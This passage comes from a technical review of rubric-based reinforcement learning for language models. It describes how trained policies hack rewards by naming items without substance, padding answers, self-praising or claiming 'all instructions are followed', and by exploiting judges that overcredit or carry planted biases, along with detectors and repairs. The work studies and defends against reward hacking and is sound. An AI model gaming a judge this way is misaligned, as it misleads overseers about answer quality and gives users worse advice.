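The sum may not explain every result in the table. The researchers also scored the edited answers with the same criteria arranged in conjunctive groups, where a group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Naming an item then changed the reward by −0.3, so the large gain from naming does depend on adding up the criteria one by one. But deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8. That drop is small under either method, so something other than the sum must explain it, perhaps criteria that don't single out the key advice or a judge that finds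 enough of it in the rest of the answer.

There was no penalty for the needless test because no criterion forbade it. Such gaps seem to be common. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, absence criteria made up only 8.6 percent of the weight.

### Four domains, four outcomes

The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. HealthBench's consensus criteria apply only to medicine, so they compared the domains on 200 prompts each, using four general criteria. These require an answer to deal with the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only material that helps, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was again the judge.

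The last two columns of the table show the share of decided pairs in which each judge, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | Score before training | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
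| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

Medicine is the only domain where training made the answers worse on every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, one of them narrowly, even though it did worse on the general criteria.

In science, the two judges disagree almost completely. The trained model's answers were more complete and addressed the main request slightly more often, but the share that contained only helpful material fell by about 35 percentage points. When comparing whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the added completeness worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. So whether the science answers got worse depends on what the reader wants from them.

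*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the pattern to two ways of gaining reward. The first is hollow naming, as in the edit test, and the second is unrequested substance, which is correct and relevant material that no criterion calls for. The researchers made both kinds of edit to 300 answers in each domain.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance | Naming edits with no effect, out of 300 |
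|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 |

Naming something without explaining it earns a substantial reward only in medicine, where appropriateness fell the most. A science criterion may require the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conservation law, which a mention alone can't satisfy. The science model could still raise its reward by elaborating, which would explain why its answers became less focused but kept their substance.

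The fixed-rate argument doesn't explain why unrequested substance is rewarded, because material that meets no criterion earns nothing in the formula. If adding unrequested substance raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, either the new text met some criteria or it led the judge to credit criteria that the answer didn't meet. The edit test can't distinguish between these explanations, and overcrediting would be a judging error that affects any method of combining the verdicts to some degree.

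### Harder criteria and better writing

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Focal Reward* that scores on hard criteria changed during training, whereas they should have stayed the same if the policy simply went for the easiest criteria. They trained three Qwen models on general and scientific prompts with fixed weights on the criteria, using a judge that compared two answers at a time and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. They called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5.

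Training raised the average score on hard criteria by 1.5 to 2.5 points, and on easy ones by only about 0.14. Easy criteria had little room left to improve, as the simple log-odds model predicts. Some of the rise on hard criteria may be chance, because criteria picked for their low scores tend to score higher the next time. Even so, the additive reward doesn't seem to have stopped the models from improving on hard criteria.

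The hard criteria were still far behind at the end, with 29 to 42 percent of answers passing them, compared with about 88 percent for the easy ones. The answers had also become three to six times as long. Huang and colleagues give an example of compensation. A prompt asked for role play in the first person, and the reward gave a high rank to a fluent, detailed answer that ignored this instruction. Writing in the first person isn't difficult for these models, which points to a weakness in the argument. The criteria that matter most to a user may be easy to meet, as when an answer needs one sentence telling someone to call an ambulance.

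The writing results fit the fixed-rate argument least well. The writing rubrics resemble the medical ones in length and weights, and the program adds them up the same way. Unrequested substance earned more reward in writing than in science or dialogue. It also did the most damage in writing, lowering the share of answers that kept to helpful material by 37.5 points. On those figures, training should have made the writing worse, but every measure improved. The score on the WritingBench benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6.

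*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't explain the gain, but suggests that writing models may work new material into the text, while medical models add it at the end. A follow-up test gives this idea little support. The researchers added similar amounts of material either inside the answer or at the end, and its position barely changed the reward in medicine or science. In writing and dialogue the reward differed by 4 to 12 points, but the answers with the material worked in were also longer. Because the test used edited answers, it doesn't show what trained writing models do.

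A simpler possibility is that extra material improves answers to some tasks and worsens answers to others. Someone who asks for a story or a report often wants more detail, while a parent with a feverish baby needs to find one decision quickly. The experiment can't confirm this, because science differed from the other domains in both its tasks and its rubrics, which were much shorter and had some negative weights. But writing and medicine had similarly structured rubrics and opposite results, so adding up the criteria can't be enough on its own to make answers worse.

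## The case that the judge and the criteria are at fault, not the sum

If a judge never made mistakes and a rubric listed everything that makes an answer better or worse, with the right weights, a higher total would mean a better answer. On this view, an additive reward goes wrong only because real judges make mistakes and real rubrics omit criteria or weight them wrongly.

Let $t_k$ be 1 if an answer really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, while $v_k$ is still the judge's verdict. Suppose the answer's true quality $U$ is a weighted sum over the criteria in the rubric and the ones its author left out. If $T$ is the total of the judge's points before the division, then

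$$U - T = \sum_{k\ \text{in rubric}} w_k (t_k - v_k) \; + \sum_{k\ \text{left out}} w_k t_k$$

The first sum is the error from the judge's mistakes, and the second is the error from missing criteria. Both are zero when the judge is accurate and the rubric is complete.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a limit on the damage from missing criteria. They compare the gradient, which sets the direction of the next training update, under the true reward ($g_U$) and under the incomplete rubric ($g_R$):

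$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\; \sum_{k\ \text{left out}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The other factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, because a yes/no criterion can change an answer's reward by at most its own weight. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the largest possible error, but it may not lower the actual error.

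Both formulas assume that quality is a weighted sum. For the father with chest pain, the rest of the advice may be worth little if he never calls an ambulance. If so, the value of the other criteria depends on whether the response tells him to call one, and no fixed weights express that exactly. A defender of the sum can say that the call for an ambulance had too little weight, but raising its weight would only approximate this dependence.

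### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the strong judge. GPT-OSS-120B agreed much more often with frontier models but cost more to run.

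A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the trained policy's answers against the same criteria. Since the answers, criteria, weights and formula were identical, any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from the difference in judges.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts per domain. A criterion was newly credited if the training judge marked it as met in this test but not in the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 78, the rate is 39 percent.

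| Domain | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Under the strong judge, the rate did not trend upward. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points. Using a more capable policy therefore didn't prevent the increase.

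Mahmoud and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because a single dissenting panel member is enough to clear a criterion. But a judge's random mistakes would also tend to appear among newly credited criteria. Even if a policy stopped changing, a noisy judge would still flip some verdicts from no to yes, and most of those might be wrong. As real improvements run out, such flips make up a larger share of newly credited criteria, so the rate could rise without the policy learning anything new about the judge.

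The rewards are better evidence. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end, but the panel's reward did not. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The weak judge therefore reduced the policy's improvement, but on these rubric-based measures the policy still ended well above its starting point.

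The panel's members are about as accurate as one of the judges they check, GPT-OSS-120B, and more accurate than another, GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each domain. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

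By the experts' standard, the weak judge was only four to six points behind the strong one. But older models wrote those answers, and no policy had trained against either judge. A judge's weaknesses may matter much more once a policy has trained against that judge for hundreds of steps. The panel and GPT-OSS-120B may also make some of the same mistakes, which would make the strong judge look better than it is.

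### What the judge gets wrong

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three items, each explained, and the judge accepts a few relevant examples |
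| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer makes a recommendation but never gives the required reason for it |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the specific claim |

One criterion in these rubrics requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge that matches too loosely might credit an answer that says only that pregnancy affects the blood.

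The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from judging by rubric in general rather than from a weakness in one model.

Better-written criteria could prevent some of the mistakes in the first group. If a criterion requires both a diagnosis and the evidence for it, the author can split it into two questions so that the judge can't give full credit for half an answer. The additive reward will then give partial credit to an answer that contains only one of the two, which may or may not be what the author wants.

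Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, examined a more extreme form of overcrediting, in which the judge gives credit for required content that is completely absent. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only states that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

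To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion but kept the general statements around it. In a control version, it deleted general statements and kept the required content. Two judges then scored the original and edited answers. The table shows how often a judge that credited the original also credited the edited version.

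| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If GPT-5.5 made the edits properly, the first column should be close to zero. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but most probably did not. The result may explain why, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, deleting the key advice from a medical answer hardly lowered the reward under either way of combining the criteria. The judge there may also have credited advice that was no longer in the answer, though the two papers used different judges.

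Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

### Planting a bias in the judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a flaw they chose themselves. They call the setup CHERRL.

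One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second copy looks for a particular feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The training reward is

$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is the ordinary rubric score and $b$ is the second copy's result. Because the researchers record $J$ separately, they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

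The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. It planted four biases in the judge, which gave a bonus for particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing phrase or praise of the answer itself. It dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had grown noticeably and the rewarded feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

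Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It didn't appear for warm closings in instruction following or for the fixed format in health, perhaps because answers in those areas rarely have these features. The table gives the final score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, or on HealthBench.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Hacking starts at step | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (31.7 before training) | None | – | 33.3 |
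| | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health (42.8 before training) | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Warm closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

All six biased judges led to worse scores than the unbiased one, and four left the policy worse than it was before training. Since the policy, the prompts and the rubrics stayed the same, this is the clearest causal evidence that a flaw in the judge alone can turn useful training into harmful training.

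Wang and colleagues also looked at why some biases took much longer to exploit than others. For the first 60 steps of each run, they compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, with odds about half as high, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Particular words and warm closings were about equally common in both, and the policy began exploiting them within 120 steps. They argue that training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that often accompanies good answers spreads before the bonus matters much. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

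A smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. In the HealthBench run with particular words, hacking started at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3.

Even 0.3 is large compared with a mistake on one criterion, which adds only about 0.03 to the reward in a rubric of 30 equal items. CHERRL adds its bonus to the whole answer's score, so it best represents a bias that sways many verdicts at once, as self-praise might. It doesn't test whether small, separate mistakes would have the same effect.

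### Knowing when to stop

A team that can only afford a weak judge can't tell from the reward when its policy has stopped improving. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training reward peaked at or just before the last test. Judging every answer with three frontier models would show the problem, but it is expensive.

They propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those answers is when it sees only the prompt, and how probable it is when it also sees the rubric. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

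$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}{\text{length of } y}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer written with the rubric in view. The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes such answers more likely. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

Within each run, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gap works as a stopping signal, but by this measure its advantage over the training reward was small.

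The gap compares the policy's normal behaviour with the same policy's behaviour when it follows the rubric. If the rubric leaves something out, the answers used as the standard will too, so the gap won't reveal the omission.

Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned a panel reward of 0.75 when shown the medical rubrics. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubrics. The higher score might mean that most of the criteria are within the model's ability, or that the model copied facts from the rubrics. For example, a criterion about plasma volume in pregnancy contains the fact that the answer has to state.

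Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that searches the training logs for hacking. It has access to the answers and their total rewards, but not to the planted bias. By comparing early and late answers, the best version of the agent located the start of hacking to within 20 steps of the reference, on average, across the six runs. A simpler monitor that checked sampled steps one at a time failed to detect any hacking in three of the six runs.

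### A better judge and a worse answer

Mistaken verdicts seem to be only part of the problem, because training with the strong judge did not clearly produce better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy from that run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it.

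In the comparison without a rubric, each model also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages over the three models.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

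The instructions for these ratings weren't neutral about long answers. They told the models to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but a reader who wanted a thorough overview might be less strict. The three models did agree on the direction of the overall change.

A stronger judge still removed more than half of the decline in the overall rating in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. The criteria and the sum stayed the same. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

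Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining decline comes from what rubrics leave out. A rubric's author can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these 500 prompts into presence criteria, which require the answer to include something, and absence criteria, which require it to avoid a fault.

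| Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1 percent of the weight fitted neither type. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, gained the most, rising from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Criteria that forbid something specific, such as inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4 to 53.0 percent.

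These weights gave the policy little incentive to avoid faults. Its progress on presence criteria raised the reward by about 13 points out of 100. If it had failed every absence criterion it used to meet, it would have lost only about 4 points.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was about the same. Meeting absence criteria had almost no relation to length.

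Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since they didn't train on a rubric with more absence criteria to see whether the decline went away. They saw a milder decline on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24, and note that absence criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so that weighting can't explain the milder decline.

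The sum could also be partly responsible for this result, because it lets 13 points of added content outweigh any number of faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that changing only how the criteria are combined also affects this kind of reversal.

### Repairing the criteria

If missing criteria cause the damage, adding them should reduce it. The clearest test would be to train one policy with this repair and one without, then compare how far the reward diverges from an independent measure of quality in each case. Most published repairs have been shown only to raise benchmark scores, which is weaker evidence.

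The simplest repair is to add a criterion against a known trick. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and noticed that its answers began to include remarks such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

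He and colleagues tested this repair against hacking, but only by reading answers. In their example, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes. The policy trained without them follows most of its jokes with an explanation of which requirements the joke meets, then revises the set and repeats it until the answer breaks off. They write that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often hacking occurred with and without the criteria.

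Their reward also makes such criteria unusually powerful, because an answer that fails any criterion earns nothing. In an additive reward with ten equal criteria, self-praise that failed one criterion but misled the judge into passing two others would still raise the total.

They also improved the judge by fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 of 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. They report, again based on examples, that the fine-tuned judge was harder to fool.

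A fixed list can only rule out tricks that someone has already seen. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add new criteria during training. At each step, their method pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version of it. OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system", lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight pairs yield about eight new criteria per prompt.

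In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric's author might not have thought of either remark, but the difference is visible when the two answers are compared side by side.

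Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8 percent over training with fixed, human-written rubrics. The comparison covers held-out rubrics, win rates and public benchmarks, including GPQA. These results are good evidence that the new criteria help, but they don't show whether the policy exploited the reward less.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. A language model reads several reports on the same question, along with the sources found for them, and writes positive criteria for their strengths and negative ones for their faults. For example, it can write a negative criterion for copying text from a source word for word, which makes citations look more accurate. The judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 rather than yes or no.

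To limit the cost, a program keeps only the new criteria on which the current answers differ most, and drops any on which they all score the same. Dropping these has no effect on the GRPO update at that step. But a criterion against a trick has to be added before every answer uses the trick. Once every answer copies from its sources, for example, they all fail a criterion against copying, so the program drops it.

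Without the evolving criteria, the model's average score over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. Shao and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge that the evolving criteria incorporate, but it would also fit a policy that gradually learns to exploit a fixed rubric. They don't report how often the model copied text with and without the evolving criteria.

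Another of their results counts against the view that a strong judge is essential. They used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, to write the criteria instead of GPT-4.1 and to judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark gain was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But the benchmarks also use rubrics, so they may miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found by judging without one.

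*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) treats unnecessary criteria as a problem in their own right. It compares candidate rubrics for a prompt using made-up pairs of answers, and keeps improving the better one. The evidence for this method is also that models perform better after training.

Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* changes both the judging and the criteria. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three, so an answer with the content missing should get little credit even if the other two scores are high. Between stages of training, a program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, and a language model rewrites ambiguous criteria.

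They measured false credit carefully before designing the repair, but in their main results they assessed the repair by benchmark scores and didn't repeat the deletion test. The table compares the repair with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which changes the optimizer instead of the rubric, partly by omitting the division by the standard deviation. The questions in PubMedQA are about medical abstracts and have definite answers.

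| Model and benchmark | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO every time, but changing the optimizer produced most of the same improvement, and in one case slightly more. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered the smaller Qwen model's HealthBench-Hard score by only 1.2 points.

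Fan and Yoon also took the rubric from the end of this model's training and used it from the start to train a fresh copy. The new copy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the criteria worked because the rubric changed along with the policy's mistakes. If so, a team may not be able to write a rubric once and reuse it.

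## Whether yes/no verdicts are harder to exploit than graded ones

A judge can also give graded verdicts. It can score each criterion from 0 to 100, as in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, or report its confidence that the answer meets the criterion. A program can add up these verdicts just as it adds up yes/no ones.

Yes/no verdicts may be harder to exploit than graded ones because once an answer meets a criterion, more polish on that point adds no reward, and because rounding removes small biases in the judge's impression. But if the judge rounds a near miss up to yes, the answer gets full credit for that criterion, so training can push the model toward near misses.

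### One criterion with two parts

Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name the warning signs that need urgent care and to say where to go if one appears. The judge scores how well the answer does this, from 0 to 1. A graded reward equals that score. A yes/no reward is 1 if the score is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. The judge also has a small bias that raises the score by 0.1 when the wording is confident.

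| Content of the answer | Graded, plain wording | Graded, confident wording | Yes/no, plain wording | Yes/no, confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning signs and a vague hint about where to go | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

When the answer contains only the warning signs, or both parts in full, confident wording adds 0.1 to the graded reward and nothing to the yes/no reward, as supporters of rounding hope.

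When an answer gives only a vague hint, confident wording can earn it the whole criterion under yes/no verdicts, ten times what that wording earns under grading. Saying clearly where to go would raise the graded reward by 0.2, twice as much as confident wording does. Under yes/no verdicts the two changes earn the same, and confident wording is easier. Once the policy has learned it, giving the actual advice earns nothing more. Judges do make this kind of mistake. The most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting answers that met only part of a compound requirement.

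Rounding also removes the penalty for getting worse below the cut-off. An answer that names only the warning signs scores 0, so a policy that can't get the second part right loses no reward by leaving out the warning signs too.

Adding up many criteria can undo the protection that yes/no verdicts give against small biases. Suppose the judge's impressions across a long rubric are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.1 lifts about a tenth of them over the cut-off, which raises the yes/no total by about a tenth of its maximum, roughly as much as it would raise the graded total. Rounding to yes or no therefore protects the total only if few impressions lie just below the cut-off.

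Splitting the criterion into two half-point items also restores the lost levels, since their sum can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Coarser rewards for whole answers

Two papers report that coarser rewards reduce reward hacking, but both use one score for the whole answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers. Its method runs a reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the results to sort answers into a few reward levels. Training on these levels led to less reward hacking and better policies than training on the original scores.

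*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, based its reward on the estimated probability that an answer is better than a reference answer. With one of its reward models, turning this probability into a discrete reward gave better results than using it directly, and reward hacking began later.

In both cases the reward stays coarse after rounding, but thirty yes/no verdicts add up to a fine scale again. These results therefore support making the total coarse more than they support making each verdict coarse.

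The usual objection to coarse rewards also applies mainly when a single verdict covers the whole answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a pass/fail reward as "two plateaus with a cliff". It recommends continuous rewards, preferably ones that measure the goal itself, so that the policy can't exploit a difference between the reward and the goal. Adding up many criteria already makes a reward more gradual, even when each verdict is yes/no.

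Finer scores don't always help. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judges give one overall rating with the rubric in view. They replaced each judge's whole-number rating with an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. They also gave the more confident judge more weight. The policy trained on these scores reached 0.330 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the policy trained on whole-number ratings from the best single judge. The experiment also changed the number of judges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores.

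### Ranking answers by verdict or by confidence

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compares yes/no and graded verdicts on the same individual criteria. The judge has to answer "Yes" or "No", and its raw confidence score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which is positive when the judge leans towards yes. The researchers add up the raw scores, the scores rounded to yes or no, or the corresponding probabilities of a yes, and check which totals rank the judged answers correctly.

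The answers come from two collections. PointRubric, introduced in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, has six criteria and four answers per prompt, and GPT-4o's verdicts are treated as the correct labels. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria and six answers per prompt, and its labels also come from a model. The correct order ranks answers by how many criteria they meet according to these labels. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the totals put every pair of answers in the correct order.

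| Judge and collection | Yes/no | Probability | Raw confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 31.41 | 74.58 | 75.30 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 2.30 | 13.45 | 14.87 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 62.83 | 85.13 | 84.89 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 17.17 | 36.11 | 36.99 |

Yes/no verdicts do much worse, but this measure penalizes ties heavily. If one answer meets four criteria and another meets three, a single mistake can give both a total of four. The tie counts as an error, and one error fails the whole group. Confidence scores rarely tie. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the confidence scores corrected none of the pairs that the yes/no totals had reversed, so their advantage there came entirely from breaking ties.

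Another measure treats ties more fairly. It is the share of cases in which the answer with the highest total is really the best, with partial credit when several answers tie for first place. On PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.0 percent with yes/no verdicts and 96.2 percent with raw confidence. The gap was still large for Mistral-7B, which scored 68.1 percent with yes/no verdicts and 87.1 percent with raw confidence. Rounding seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the judge is good and the aim is to find the best answer.

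The researchers also tried flattening only one side of the scale. When they set all of Mistral-7B's negative scores to zero, it still ordered 74.58 percent of PointRubric groups correctly. When they set all its positive scores to zero instead, the figure fell to 32.37 percent. Most of the useful information was therefore in the confidence of its yes verdicts. If those verdicts had all been correct, flattening them should have reduced accuracy only slightly, so Mistral-7B's cut-off for a yes is probably too low. For Qwen3.6-27B, the negative scores mattered more. How much rounding reduces accuracy thus depends on whether the judge's cut-off is in the right place.

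These results all measure how well the judges rank fixed answers, not how easily they can be exploited, since no policy had trained against either judge. A judge's confidence may be a good guide to quality on such answers but become a poor one once a policy has learned what raises it.

GRPO could make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps between rewards. Between 57 and 94 percent of the probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and collection, so the differences that break ties can be tiny. Magnifying them helps if the judge's confidence still reflects quality, but does harm if the policy has learned to inflate that confidence.

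The researchers also trained policies, but none on yes/no verdicts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on writing prompts, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and ran each version three times. The WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw confidence as the reward and to 48.5 with probabilities. Qwen3.6-27B had ranked answers about equally well with both, so ranking accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward worked in training.

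A third version reached 52.2 by clipping every raw score to a range estimated from the current group. Clipping, like a yes/no verdict, limits how much an answer can gain by making the judge more and more confident about one criterion, but it keeps the differences in the middle of the range, which a yes/no verdict discards. This result supports capping the reward for extra polish, but not discarding the middle grades.

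### Training on verdicts with more levels

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes close to a direct test. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same science rubrics and changed only the judge. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model giving yes/no verdicts. The others were probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer meets a criterion. GPT-4o then scored the resulting models on a scale from 0 to 1.

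| Judge used in training | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 |
| 8-billion model, yes/no | 0.594 |
| 8-billion model, probe | 0.506 |
| 1.7-billion model, probe | 0.643 |

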